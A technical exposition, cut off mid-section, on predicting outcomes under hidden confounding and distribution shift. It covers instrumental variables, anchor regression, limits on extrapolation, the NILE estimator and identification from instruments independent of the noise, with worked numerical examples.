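# Prediction under hidden confounding in nonlinear models: control functions and independent instruments

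## Hidden confounding, shifting data and what an instrument adds

Prediction under hidden confounding means forecasting an outcome from covariates when an unobserved variable influences both, and when the data at prediction time may follow a different distribution from the training data. If the distribution stays the same, the conditional mean of the outcome given the covariates has the smallest average squared error of any predictor, even with confounding. Confounding becomes a problem for prediction when the distribution also shifts.

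Imbens (2014), in *Instrumental Variables*, describes a 1951 model by A. D. Roy in which each person chooses hunting or fishing, whichever brings the larger catch. Suppose someone regresses the value of the daily catch on occupation. People who fish tend to have a talent for it, so their average catch predicts the catch of the next person who chooses to fish quite well. That average would be far too high if the game disappeared and the hunters had to fish as well. Talent is the hidden confounder because it affects both the covariate (occupation) and the outcome (the catch), and nobody recorded it. Occupation helped predict the catch partly because it indicated talent, and it stops doing so once something other than talent moves people between occupations.

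### The model and the task

Write X for the covariates, Y for the outcome and H for the hidden confounder. Two equations cover most of what follows:

Y = f0(X) + U

X = M0 Z + V

The structural function f0 describes how Y responds when someone sets X from outside. Z is the instrument, also called an exogenous variable. It is observed in the training data, affects X, and is independent of U and V. U is the outcome noise, V is the part of X that Z does not account for, and M0 is a matrix of coefficients. H affects both U and V, and the resulting dependence between them is the confounding.

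*Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) uses this model and gives two examples of what Z could be: a label for the hospital that a patient record came from, or the latitude and longitude of a house whose price is to be predicted. Giving the predictor Z along with X helps little in either case, because a new hospital has a label that never occurred in training, and coordinates from a new district force the predictor to extrapolate. The predictor f therefore uses X alone, and Z serves during training as a record of how the data have shifted so far.

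An intervention on Z changes the distribution of Z but not f0, M0 or the joint distribution of U and V. The distributions of X and Y change as a result. The worst-case risk of a predictor f is the largest value of E[(Y − f(X))²] over a stated set of test distributions, such as all those that some family of interventions on Z can produce. The set must be limited because no predictor can have a useful guarantee against every distribution.

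### One covariate, one instrument

Let Z and V be independent standard normal variables, and let

X = Z + V, Y = X + V.

The structural function is f0(x) = x, with slope 1. The outcome noise U equals V, so V is also the hidden confounder.

Least squares gives a different slope, 1.5, because the covariance of X and Y is 3 and the variance of X is 2. Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020), in *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, write the excess over the causal slope in the general linear case as Cov(X)⁻¹ Cov(X, H) δ, where δ is the effect of H on Y. Here the excess is ½ × 1 × 1 = 0.5, and more data will not remove it.

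Is 1.5 a mistake? For prediction on data like the training data it is the right answer. A predictor with slope b leaves the residual

Y − bX = (1 − b)Z + (2 − b)V,

and if an intervention changes the standard deviation of Z from 1 to k, the risk is (1 − b)²k² + (2 − b)². For the least-squares slope this is 0.25 + 0.25k². For the structural slope it is 1 at every k, because Z has dropped out of the residual. With k = 1, as in training, least squares has half the error of the structural slope, 0.5 against 1. The two are level at k = 1.73 (the square root of 3). At k = 10 the risks are 25.25 and 1.

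In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) split the risk of a predictor f under an intervention into the mean squared gap between f and f0, the variance of U, and a cross term between U and the gap. For slope 1.5, these are 0.25(k² + 1), 1 and −1. The negative cross term is the reduction in risk that least squares gets by treating X as a clue to V. It stays at −1 however far Z spreads, while the error from the wrong slope grows with k². The paper also proves a more general result. Among linear predictors, f0 is the only worst-case optimal choice if the interventions make the variance of X grow without bound in every direction.

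An invariant predictor is one whose residual has the same distribution under every shift in the set. In the example, the line with slope 1 is the only invariant predictor among straight lines through the origin.

Invariance always depends on the kind of shift, though, and the structural slope is not safe against every kind. If Z keeps its distribution and the standard deviation of V rises to 10 instead, the structural slope has a risk of 100 and least squares has a risk of 25.25. *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which the mean of the hidden confounder shifts and least squares beats the true causal coefficient throughout the range of shifts plotted. The guarantees in this field concern interventions on Z, so anyone who expects the hidden variable itself to drift needs to check whether Z also acts on that variable before relying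 on them.

### Finding the invariant slope without seeing V

V is unobserved, so we need another way to recover the slope of 1. We can use the instrument Z if it meets three conditions: Z is related to X (relevance), Z is unrelated to the hidden confounder (independence), and Z affects Y only through X (exclusion). *A Practical Introduction to Regression-based Causal Inference in Meteorology (II)* (2025) derives the estimator by multiplying the outcome equation through by Z, which in the example gives ZY = ZX + ZV. When we take expectations, the last term vanishes because Z and V are independent. This leaves E[ZY] = E[ZX], so the slope E[ZY]/E[ZX] equals 1.

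Stated for any predictor, the requirement is the moment condition

E[Z(Y − f(X))] = 0,

which means that the residual has zero correlation with the instrument. For linear predictors it has a unique solution exactly when the matrix E[ZXᵀ] has full column rank. Saengkyongam, Henckel and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Independent Instruments*, discuss this under its usual name, the rank condition. It requires at least as many instruments as covariates, and with one of each it reduces to E[ZX] ≠ 0.

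Two-stage least squares estimates the slope from this condition. Jakobsen and Peters (2020), in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE*, credit the method to the econometrician Henri Theil, in 1953. The first stage regresses X on Z, and the second regresses Y on the fitted values from the first. In the example, the fitted value is Z, and regressing Y = Z + 2V on Z gives slope 1. The method works because the fitted values contain only the variation in X that comes from Z, and none that comes from V. With more instruments than covariates, there may be no slope that satisfies every sample moment condition exactly. Two-stage least squares then minimizes the part of the residual that Z can linearly predict.

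When the instrument is weak or the sample is small, two-stage least squares estimates can vary so much that ordinary least squares, though biased, comes closer to the structural coefficient; Jakobsen and Peters cite a result of this kind from 1971. The fit also can't show whether Z is related to the confounder, because with one instrument and one covariate the moment condition has a solution whenever E[ZX] ≠ 0. Imbens stresses that the case for an instrument rests on subject-matter knowledge.

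### Anchor regression: shifts of limited size

Slope 1 is the right choice against shifts of any size, and an expensive one if k never gets beyond 2. Anchor regression, the method of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, covers the ground in between. Let R = Y − bᵀX be the residual of a linear predictor and let P R be the part of it that a linear regression on Z can predict. The method picks the b that minimises

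E[(R − P R)²] + γ E[(P R)²].

At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. As γ grows, the penalty on correlation between the residual and the instrument dominates, and the solution approaches two-stage least squares. At γ = 0 the method regresses Y on X after removing the linear effect of Z from both.

In the example, the objective is (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)², which is the earlier risk formula with γ in place of k². Minimising it therefore minimises the risk under an intervention that multiplies the variance of Z by γ. The solution is b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ), which equals 2 at γ = 0, 1.5 at γ = 1 and 1.25 at γ = 3.

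| Predictor | Slope | Risk at k = 1 | k = 1.73 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 3 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.13 | 6.81 |
| Structural slope | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At k = 1.73, where least squares and the structural slope have equal error, anchor regression with γ = 3 has a quarter less error than either. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that in linear models, for every b, the anchor regression objective equals the largest risk over all interventions on Z whose second moment in every direction is at most γ times its training value. The b that minimises the objective therefore has the smallest worst-case risk of any linear predictor for shifts up to that size.

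The guarantee does not extend to shifts beyond that size. In the table's example, the risk of the γ = 3 predictor passes 1 at k = 2.65, and beyond that point the structural slope is better. Christiansen and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the test shifts fall outside the set the predictor was tuned for. The training distribution does not determine γ, so choosing it requires a judgement about how much larger future shifts will be than past ones.

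Anchor regression has a more modest aim, so it requires weaker assumptions about Z. The variable may act directly on Y or on the hidden confounder, which would disqualify it as an instrument. The structural coefficient can then no longer be identified, but the bound on the risk still holds and also covers shifts that act through those direct paths. Jakobsen and Peters show that the estimator belongs to the K-class, a family of estimators that econometricians have used since the 1950s, and that the guarantee for bounded shifts holds whether or not the data identify the structural coefficient. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) applies the method to intensive-care data, where few would defend the claim that the source of a record affects the outcome only through the measured covariates.

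One weakness of anchor regression is the shape of the set of shifts it protects against. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) considers training data from separate environments, where the objective becomes the average residual variance within environments plus γ times the average squared mean residual. The protected set is then an ellipsoid, and the average shift in training determines its proportions. In one example, 90% of the data come with a shift of size 1 in the first covariate and 10% with a shift of size 3 in the second. The mean squared shift is the same in both directions, so covering the rare shift requires γ of at least 10. This also protects against large shifts in the first covariate that are absent from the training data, which makes predictions less accurate in the common environments. Londschien proposes averaging the squared mean residuals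 over only the worst fraction of the data. If that fraction is 10%, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shift.

### Partial invariance

In the example, robustness to strong shifts means giving up everything the confounder could contribute to the forecast, but only because Z moves the single covariate. Suppose we rename that covariate X1 and add a second, X2 = V + W, where W is another independent standard normal, leaving everything else unchanged. X2 has no effect on Y, so the structural function is still x1, with risk 1.

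X2 is still informative about V, and it does not depend on Z. The predictor x1 + ½x2 has residual V − ½(V + W) = ½V − ½W, which does not contain Z, so its risk is 0.5 at every k, half that of the structural function. Least squares on both covariates gives (4/3)x1 + (1/3)x2, with risk (k² + 2)/9, which is 0.33 in training and 11.3 at k = 10.

A predictor may use confounded information as long as the shifts do not affect that information. Gnecco and colleagues show that whenever Z moves X in fewer directions than X has, some combinations Rᵀx do not move with Z, and adding any function of them to f0 produces another invariant predictor. In the example with two covariates and one instrument, the moment condition fixes the coefficient of x1 at 1 but does not constrain the coefficient of x2. The effect of X2 on Y is therefore underidentified, but a forecaster can still use the most predictive invariant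 candidate, which the training data determine in this example. Jakobsen and Peters build an estimator on this idea. Among all linear coefficients whose residuals pass a test for zero correlation with Z, it chooses the one with the smallest training error. The boosted control function extends the idea to nonlinear f0.

The reduction in risk depends on X2 not shifting. If an intervention from some other source shifted X2 by 10, the risk of x1 + ½x2 would rise by 25, while the risk of the structural function would not change.

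### What linearity was doing

All of these methods check a predictor by the correlation between its residual and Z, which is enough for linear models. If f0 and f are both linear, the residual is a linear function of Z plus noise that is independent of Z. As long as no component of Z is a linear combination of the others, zero correlation implies that the coefficients on Z are zero. The distribution of Z can then change in any way, including to values that never occurred in training, without affecting the residual.

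The argument fails for nonlinear functions because the moment condition gives only one equation per instrument, and infinitely many functions in a flexible class can satisfy it. In the single-covariate example, f(x) = x + 0.1(x² − 2) leaves a residual that has zero correlation with Z, because the added term is an even function and both Z and V are symmetric around zero. Its training risk is 1.08, only slightly higher than the structural function's risk of 1, but at k = 10 its risk is 303.

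Choosing the most predictive function among those that meet the condition would rule out the quadratic, which does slightly worse in training than f0, but this rule can fail in other cases. Gnecco and colleagues give a small example. Let Z take the values −1, 0 and 1 with probabilities 5/12, 1/6 and 5/12, let V and W be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and set X = Z + V and Y = V + W. X has no effect on Y, so f0 = 0. Consider the function that equals x − 1 for x between 0 and 2, and x + 1 for x between −2 and 0. When Z is 1 or −1, it recovers V exactly. When Z is 0, it is too high or too low by 1 with equal probability, so the errors average to zero. The residual therefore has mean zero at each value of Z, which is a stricter requirement than zero correlation. The function's training risk is 1/2, against 2/3 for f0, so the rule would select it over f0. Yet under an intervention that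 holds Z at 0, its risk is 4/3, twice that of f0, although X stays within its training range.

This is because in a nonlinear model Z can change the spread or shape of the residual without changing its mean. Saengkyongam and colleagues point out that moment conditions detect only shifts in the mean, and they instead require full independence between Z and the residual. Independence rules out the function above, but it is not sufficient for support-extending shifts, which move X outside its training values. Two curves can agree at every training value of X and differ just beyond that range, which two straight lines cannot do.

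## Which shifts can be guarded against: limits on extrapolation and the NILE method

No amount of training data can determine f0 where X took no values. Christiansen and colleagues ask more generally whether the training data contain enough information to choose a good predictor for a given set of shifts. Their model keeps the outcome equation Y = f0(X) + U but allows a nonlinear first stage, X = g(Z) + V. The two equations need not describe the true causal order, because they only have to reproduce the training distribution and generate the test distributions. The model can even cover some cases in which Y causes a covariate, with the noise in Y serving as H. It does not allow the mechanism that generates Y or H to change.

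### One predictor for every model that fits

Several models may reproduce the training distribution exactly but imply different outcomes under an intervention. The forecaster cannot tell which model is true, and so needs one predictor that works in all of them. Christiansen and colleagues therefore define distribution generalization as possible if, for every ε > 0, there is a single function f whose worst-case risk is within ε of the lowest achievable in each model of the class that reproduces the training distribution.

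A predictor with a large error can satisfy the definition if no other predictor would do much better, for example when the outcome is mostly noise. The definition also assumes that the training distribution is known perfectly, so when generalization is impossible in this sense, more data of the same kind will not help.

### Four kinds of intervention

Suppose X is the dose of a drug, Y is the patient's response, and H is the severity of the illness, which affects both X and Y but is not recorded. Z is the hospital's prescribing habit, and doses in the training data range from 0 to 5 mg.

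An intervention is confounding-removing if it makes X independent of H, as when a trial assigns doses at random. It is confounding-preserving if H enters the new X only through V, the same term as before. For example, every doctor might be told to add 1 mg to the dose they would otherwise have chosen. All interventions on Z are also confounding-preserving, because they change g(Z) but not V.

The other distinction concerns the range of X. Interventions are support-reducing if X stays within its training support, as when a guideline cuts all doses above 4 mg to 4 mg. They are support-extending if X leaves that support, as when the extra 1 mg raises the largest dose from 5 mg to 6 mg.

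These properties can occur in any combination. A lottery over doses from 0 to 5 mg removes confounding within the support, and a lottery over 0 to 10 mg removes it while extending the support. Giving everyone 3 mg counts as both removing and preserving confounding, since the new dose does not depend on V. Some interventions do neither, such as when doctors start to dose by the result of a new severity test, so that H affects X by a route that did not exist in training.

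### When the structural function is the best choice

If the set contains at least one confounding-removing intervention, f0 is worst-case optimal. The risk of f0 is E[U²] under every intervention in this framework, and another function f can have lower risk only if the cross term in the previous section's split of the risk is negative. Under a confounding-removing intervention, X and U are independent and U has mean zero, so the cross term is zero and the risk of f is at least E[U²]. The worst-case risk of f over the whole set is therefore also at least E[U²], even if f has lower risk than f0 under other interventions.

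In the earlier example, X = Z + V and Y = X + V. Suppose a lottery now assigns X instead, keeping its variance at 2. The risk of the least-squares line, which has slope 1.5, rises from 0.5 to 0.25 × 2 + 1 = 1.5, while the risk of f0 stays at 1. The lottery removes the dependence of X on V without changing the range of X.

If every intervention in the set preserves confounding, another function may do better than f0. Christiansen and colleagues prove that this function still does at least as well as f0 in the worst case on any subset of those interventions. But it can do worse than f0 when the shifts fall outside the set it was tuned for, as anchor regression did. Their counterexample for misjudged sets shifts X by a constant c. In the running example, the risk of slope b under such a shift is (1 − b)²(1 + c²) + (2 − b)². A forecaster who expects c to lie between 0 and 1 should choose b =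 4/3, which has a worst-case risk of 0.67. If c is actually 2, the risk of this line is 1, the same as f0's, and if c is 10, it is 11.7.

The training data must also determine the optimal function. Suppose an instrument has identified f0 on the support of X. Since g(Z) is the conditional mean of X given Z, the analyst can compute both U = Y − f0(X) and V = X − g(Z) for every observation, which gives the joint distribution of Z, U and V. Under a confounding-preserving intervention, the new X is a function of Z, V and fresh noise. The analyst can therefore derive the test distribution and find the best predictor for it, whether or not that is f0.

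Christiansen and colleagues derive sufficient conditions from this reasoning. For interventions on X, the condition is that the set of interventions either contains a confounding-removing intervention or consists only of confounding-preserving ones.

| Intervention | X stays within its training support | X leaves its training support |
|---|---|---|
| On X | The data identify f0 on the support | In addition, the values of f0 on the support determine it everywhere |
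| On Z | The data identify f0 on the support, and g at the new values of Z | In addition, the values of f0 on the support determine it everywhere |

The conditions are not all necessary. Anchor regression, for one, does without identification of f0 when everything is linear and the shifts are bounded.

### Three impossibility results

Three further results describe what goes wrong without such conditions. Each proof constructs models that agree on the training data but require different predictors.

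In the first, the intervention changes how H enters X. Suppose the model is linear and H = σE, where E is standardised noise and the scale σ is unknown. Both X and Y contain the term H/σ, which equals E, so the training distribution is the same for every σ and no data from it can reveal σ. Now let the intervention set X equal to H. If f0 has slope 1 and the other noise in Y has variance 1, then Y = X + X/σ + noise, and the best slope is 1 + 1/σ. For σ = 1 that is slope 2, with risk 1. If the true σ is 10, slope 2 has a risk of 82. The structural slope has a risk of 2 for every σ, which is twice the minimum. Christiansen and colleagues show that every slope except the structural one can be arbitrarily bad in some model that fits the training distribution. A strong instrument does not help, because the problem remains even when f0 is known exactly.

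The second result concerns f0 outside the support of X. Suppose we know only that f0 is continuous, and the interventions move X into a region with no training data. For any candidate predictor f, we can construct a rival structural function that agrees with f0 throughout the support, lies a distance c above f in part of the new region, and is continuous in between. The rival model fits the training data perfectly because the two structural functions differ only where there are no data. Under the rival model, the error of f in that region grows with c², while the rival structural function still has a risk of E[U²]. Since c can be arbitrarily large, the shortfall of f has no upper limit. This argument does not depend on hidden confounding. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) likewise calls extrapolation ill-posed in a setting without noise, because the true function could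 behave in infinitely many ways outside the domain of the data.

The third result is less obvious because it holds even when f0 is linear. Suppose g can be any continuous function and some interventions fix Z at values it never took in training. The data do not determine g at those values, so we cannot know how far X will move. In the running example, setting g(Z) to a fixed value m has the same effect on the risk as multiplying the standard deviation of Z by m. The best slope is 1.5 if m is at most 1 and about 1.01 if m can be 10, and we cannot tell from the training data which case applies.

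Every function other than f0 can again be arbitrarily bad, and f0 is again not optimal, though its risk stays at E[U²] wherever X ends up. Using f0 is therefore safe here and gives up only the gain from exploiting the confounding. However, one can no longer tune a predictor to shifts of limited size, as anchor regression does, without restricting g, for instance to linear functions. Christiansen and colleagues note that a categorical Z causes a similar problem. For example, a hospital absent from the training data may have patients whose covariates fall outside the observed range, and the other hospitals' data don't determine where.

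These are all impossibility results. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, ask how much protection is still possible. For each predictor, they take the largest worst-case risk over all models that fit the training data, then look for the predictor that minimizes it. No algorithm can guarantee a lower risk than this minimum. They derive it for linear models in which test shifts may move X in directions that the training shifts did not cover, and prove that existing robust methods do not achieve it. On gene-expression data, the existing methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from unseen environments. If f0 were only assumed to be continuous, the largest worst-case risk would be infinite for every predictor once X leaves its support, so f0 must first be restricted.

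### A limit on the slope

The mildest restriction that Christiansen and colleagues analyse is a bound K on the slope of f0. Let d be the largest distance by which the interventions take X outside its support. Suppose the data identify f0 on the support and at least one intervention removes confounding. Then any function that equals f0 on the support, and also respects the slope bound, has a worst-case risk that exceeds the lowest possible by at most

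4d²K² + 4dK sd(U).

Two functions that agree at the edge of the support can separate at a rate of at most 2K, because one can rise and the other fall, each with slope at most K. At distance d from the edge, the gap is at most 2dK, and the first term is the square of this bound. The second term bounds the cross term between the gap and U, and it disappears if every intervention in the set removes confounding.

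For d = 0.5, K = 2 and sd(U) = 1, each term is 4 and the bound is 8. The lowest possible worst-case risk is Var(U) = 1, so the guarantee allows a risk of up to 9, which is weak for a step of half a unit. At d = 0.1 the bound falls to 0.96, which still allows the error nearly to double. If all interventions preserve confounding, the corresponding bound for a worst-case optimal function is 12d²K² + 32dK sd(U), which is 44 for the first set of numbers. These are upper limits, and the authors leave open how sharp they are. Still, a slope bound alone is useful in practice only very close to the training data.

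Exact generalization requires a class of functions in which the values on the support determine the function everywhere. Polynomials of a given degree form such a class, provided the support contains enough points. So do differentiable functions that extend linearly outside the support.

### How NILE works

NILE, short for "Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator", is Christiansen and colleagues' estimator based on straight-line continuation. It handles one covariate and one instrument and has five steps.

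NILE first represents f on the observed range of X, from a to b, as a weighted sum of k cubic B-splines. These are smooth, bump-shaped functions, each nonzero over only a short stretch of the range. Estimating f then means estimating the k weights, and the model is linear in these weights.

Linear instrumental-variable theory requires at least k instruments for k weights, but there is only one Z. The second step creates the k instruments by applying another set of k spline functions, C1 to Ck, to Z. Each is valid because a function of Z is as unrelated to U as Z itself. The moment conditions E[Cj(Z)(Y − f(X))] = 0 then have a unique solution if the matrix of expected products between the two sets of splines has full rank. This is a demanding requirement because an instrument with only three distinct values, like the one in the previous section's counterexample, gives at most three linearly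 independent functions, however many splines are applied to it.

The third step sets up the loss,

Σ(Yi − f(Xi))² + λ Σ m(Zi)² + ρ ∫ f″(x)² dx.

Here m is a smooth curve fitted to the residuals as a function of Z. The first sum is ordinary squared error, the second penalises the part of the residuals that Z can predict, and the integral penalises curvature in f. At λ = 0 the method is a smoothed least-squares regression of Y on X, and as λ grows it approaches two-stage least squares. The smoothing matters because plain two-stage least squares degrades with many instruments. If there are as many spline functions of Z as observations, the first stage reproduces the data exactly and the estimate is the same as the least-squares estimate.

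In the fourth step, NILE first sets the amount of smoothing by cross-validation. It then searches for the smallest λ at which a statistical test, at the 5% level, no longer rejects the hypothesis that the residuals have mean zero at every value of Z. The default test also assumes that the residuals have constant variance. Finally, NILE multiplies ρ by 1 + λ so that the larger loss does not outweigh the curvature penalty.

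The rule comes from PULSE, the linear estimator of Jakobsen and Peters, and *Causality and Generalizability* (Jakobsen, 2021) explains the reasoning. Two-stage least squares with as many instruments as covariates forces the sample covariance between instrument and residual to be exactly zero. In a finite sample, even the true coefficients would leave a small nonzero covariance, so the constraint is too strict and makes the estimates unstable. Accepting any coefficients the test cannot reject makes it possible to reduce the prediction error.

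The last step extends the fitted curve beyond a and b along its tangents. To the right of b, the prediction is f(b) + f′(b)(x − b).

### The consistency guarantee

Christiansen and colleagues prove that NILE's worst-case risk comes arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, with probability approaching one as the sample grows. With confounding, the weights for any fixed λ converge to the wrong values, and a test with enough power eventually rejects them. The chosen λ must then grow without bound, so the estimator approaches two-stage least squares. Without confounding, least squares is already consistent, so λ can stay small without harm.

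The theorem assumes that f0 belongs to the spline class, that the rank condition holds, and that the spline basis and smoothing are fixed in advance. In practice, the algorithm chooses the basis and smoothing from the data. The theorem also requires the second moment of X to stay bounded over the set of interventions, because any error in the estimated slope at the edge of the observed range is multiplied by the distance beyond that edge.

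The set must also contain a confounding-removing intervention. This excludes the case where only Z shifts, because V remains part of X, so X stays confounded. NILE still estimates f0 in that case, but another predictor may do better if the shifts in Z are limited in size.

### Simulations

In the main experiments, Christiansen and colleagues fitted each method to 200 observations and used 50 spline functions for NILE. X was a weighted sum of Z, H and independent noise, all uniform between −1 and 1, with weights chosen to keep its variance at 1/3. The outcome was Y = f0(X) + 0.3H + 0.2 × noise, so the lowest possible worst-case risk was 0.043. They drew f0 at random from smooth curves that become straight outside the central 90% of the distribution of X. The test interventions fixed X at any value between −x and x, for x up to 2, and the reported risk is the worst-case risk averaged over 100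 such curves.

NILE was compared with NPREGIV, a nonparametric instrumental-variable estimator with no rule for extrapolation, and with its own λ = 0 version, a least-squares fit that extrapolates linearly but ignores confounding. With no confounding, NILE's average λ was 0.015 and its results were indistinguishable from least squares. At two increasing levels of confounding, the average λ rose to 2.4 and 5.1, and least squares became increasingly biased. NPREGIV was slightly better than NILE inside the training range but worse for stronger interventions. When Z had no effect on X, NILE again coincided with least squares, avoiding the large variance that weak instruments usually cause. As the instrument grew stronger, NILE clearly outperformed both alternatives on interventions that included values outside the training data.

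Part of this advantage may come from smoothing rather than the instrument. A larger λ also raises the curvature penalty, and a smoother curve extrapolates better when the true function is linear outside the range of the data. The authors suggest this explanation but offer no theory to support it.

The design favoured NILE because f0 was linear beyond the edges. A further experiment added curvature there, drawn at random between −κ and κ, for κ from 0 to 4. At κ = 4, a tangent drawn where the curvature begins is off by up to 2 at a distance of 1 beyond that point, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Performance fell as κ rose, but linear extrapolation still beat the alternatives.

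Another comparison, which involved no extrapolation, used a published benchmark with X uniform between 0 and 1 and a steep logarithmic curve as f0. It measured the squared distance between the estimate and f0 over 40 simulated data sets. NILE had a lower error than Kernel IV, Deep IV, Sieve IV, a second version of NPREGIV and a kernel regression that ignores confounding. Several of these methods split the sample between their two stages, so NILE was also run on half of the data, and it still had the lowest error.

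All of these experiments used a single covariate. The method extends in principle to several covariates by using products of spline functions, but with 50 functions per covariate, three covariates require 125,000 products. Christiansen and colleagues describe the computation as burdensome even in small dimensions.

### When is a straight line a reasonable guess?

NILE extends the function in a straight line beyond the support, but Jakobsen points out that any rule that determines the function from its behaviour on the support would work equally well in theory. The data cannot determine which rule to use, and the choice is hard to avoid. Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, observe that many flexible regression methods implicitly contain such a rule. Tree ensembles, for example, extend the function as a constant.

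Some evidence suggests that a line is the better default of the two. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026), tree-based learners did noticeably worse than linear ones outside the support, although the paper also considers measurement error and nonlinearity as explanations for its models' failures. Neural networks have no dependable rule for extrapolation. *Interpretable neural network system identification method for two families of second-order systems* (2025) fits lines to a network's predictions near the edges of the data and uses those lines to extrapolate, which worked well in both systems studied. Neither paper deals with hidden confounding, but once an instrument has identified f0 on the support, the question of how the curve continues beyond it is the same.

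How far the line can be trusted depends mostly on curvature. If the second derivative of f0 beyond the edge is at most κ in absolute value, the tangent's error is at most κt²/2 at distance t. For κ = 1, this bound is 0.125 at a distance of 0.5 and 2 at a distance of 2. The slope at the edge must also be estimated, usually where observations are sparsest, and an error in the slope adds a prediction error that grows in proportion to t. A line also eventually fails for any outcome with a ceiling or a floor, such as a probability or a response that saturates with dose. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) illustrates the effect of extrapolation with ten training units and a target outside their range. When the true outcome was linear, the weakest restraint on extrapolation gave the smallest error. For a quadratic outcome, the paper predicts that a little linear extrapolation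 will help and a lot will produce a large error.

The accuracy of linear extrapolation also depends on the scale of the covariate. If f0(x) = log x and the data run from 1 to 5, the tangent at 5 predicts 2.61 at x = 10, where the true value is 2.30. With log x as the covariate, the extrapolation is exact. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) describes a related difficulty for models that learn their covariates from raw data, where an outcome that is linear in the underlying causal variables is in general nonlinear in the learned ones.

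Where no single extrapolation rule is convincing, a forecaster can report a range. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that a derivative of a chosen order is no more extreme outside the support than inside it, and derive the highest and lowest values the function could then take at each point. The midpoint has the smallest worst-case error under that assumption. If the function is linear, the two limits coincide at any distance from the support. The forecaster must still use judgement to choose the order. If f0(x) = x² and the data run from −1 to 1, the first-derivative limits at x = 1.5 are 0 and 2. The true value, 2.25, lies outside them because the slope keeps increasing outside the support. The second-derivative limits both equal 2.25. Pfister and Bühlmann also divide the width of the range by the standard deviation of the residual noise, and advise caution about any point prediction where this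 ratio exceeds 1.

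## Identifying a nonlinear effect from an instrument independent of the noise

NILE relies on the residual having mean zero at every value of Z. An instrument that takes only a few values, or that leaves the mean of X unchanged, gives too few such conditions to identify f0. The same instrument may still identify f0 if Z is fully independent of the outcome noise, and the usual argument for an instrument already implies this independence.

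### What the case for an instrument supports

Analysts often defend an instrument with a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. They remove the arrow from X to Y and check that no remaining route carries influence to Y from Z or from a cause of Z. If no such route exists, the outcome noise U comes from H and other sources unrelated to Z. Z and U are then independent, so the whole distribution of U is the same at every value of Z, which is a stronger condition than zero correlation.

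Dunker, Florens and colleagues (2013), in *Iterative Estimation of Solutions to Noisy Nonlinear Operator Equations*, observe that economists typically justify the mean-zero condition by arguing for independence, and then estimate from the weaker condition alone. They ask whether using independence directly would improve the estimate. The restriction becomes

Z is independent of Y − f(X),

and f0 always satisfies it when Y = f0(X) + U and Z is independent of U.

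### An instrument that changes only the variance

Let e, H and N be independent standard normal variables, all independent of Z, and let

X = Ze + H, Y = −2X − 4H + N.

The structural slope is −2 and the outcome noise is U = −4H + N. Z changes the spread of X, but the mean of X is zero at every value of Z, so the moment condition E[Z(Y − bX)] = 0 holds for every slope b. The same is true with Z² or any other function of Z as the instrument. Two-stage least squares therefore cannot identify the slope.

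Now take a slope that is wrong by d, b = −2 − d. Its residual is dZe + (d − 4)H + N, which has mean zero and, given Z = z, variance

d²z² + (d − 4)² + 1.

The residual variance depends on z unless d = 0, so requiring the residual to be independent of Z identifies the structural slope. If Z is standard normal, for example, least squares gives a slope of −4, which corresponds to d = 2. With that slope, the residual variance is 5 at z = 0 and 21 at z = 2, while with the structural slope it is 17 for every z.

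The argument fails if Z takes only the values −1 and 1. Then z² is always 1, and since e is symmetric around zero, Ze has the same distribution for both values of Z. Z therefore carries no information about X or Y, so every slope passes the independence test.

Even a good instrument of this type gives a weak signal near the right answer, because the dependence of the residual variance on z grows with the square of d. At d = 0.1, the residual variance is 16.21 at z = 0 and 16.25 at z = 2, a difference detectable only in a very large sample. If Z also shifted the mean of X, the mean of the residual would change in proportion to d, and small errors would be much easier to detect.

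### Two conditions for identification

Saengkyongam and colleagues write the structural function as a weighted sum of p known functions, f0(x) = φ(x)ᵀθ0. A candidate with weights θ0 − τ has residual U + φ(X)ᵀτ, so identification means that only τ = 0 passes the restriction. For zero correlation with a chosen vector of functions η(Z), such as NILE's splines, the rank condition becomes

E[η(Z)φ(X)ᵀ]τ = 0 only if τ = 0.

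For independence it is

Z is independent of U + φ(X)ᵀτ only if τ = 0.

The first condition implies the second. If U + φ(X)ᵀτ were independent of Z for some nonzero τ, every function of Z would be uncorrelated with both that sum and U, and hence with their difference φ(X)ᵀτ, which violates the first condition. The variance-only example shows that the converse is false.

In a second kind of counterexample, the instrument takes few values. Let Z be 0 or 1, let X be Z + H plus noise, and let f0 be a cubic with no constant term. A two-valued Z gives at most two independent moment conditions, which are too few to identify three coefficients. Independence of Z and the noise identifies all three, because under a wrong polynomial the residual's distribution changes shape when Z shifts X by 1.

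The third kind is stranger, because Z is independent of X itself. Suppose X equals H plus noise when Z = 1 and −H plus noise when Z = 0, where H and all noise terms are independent standard normals. X has the same distribution in both groups, but its correlation with the confounder H changes sign. If Y = X + H + noise, the residual variance for a slope of 1 − τ is 2 + 2τ + 2τ² when Z = 1 and 2 − 2τ + 2τ² when Z = 0. The two variances are equal only at τ = 0, which gives the true slope of 1.

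That result depends on f0 being a straight line. H and X² have the same joint distribution in both groups, so adding any even function of X to f0 leaves the residual independent of Z. Dunker and colleagues analyse this type of instrument without assuming linearity. They take X and U to be standard normal with correlation ρ(Z) depending on the instrument, and show that their condition for ruling out other solutions close to f0 holds exactly when the absolute value of ρ(Z) varies. A two-valued instrument satisfies this condition if, for example, the correlation is 0.2 in one group and 0.6 in the other, but not if the correlation only changes sign.

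Saengkyongam and colleagues sort the cases by how many values Z takes and how it affects X. The possibilities below are for function classes that include straight lines.

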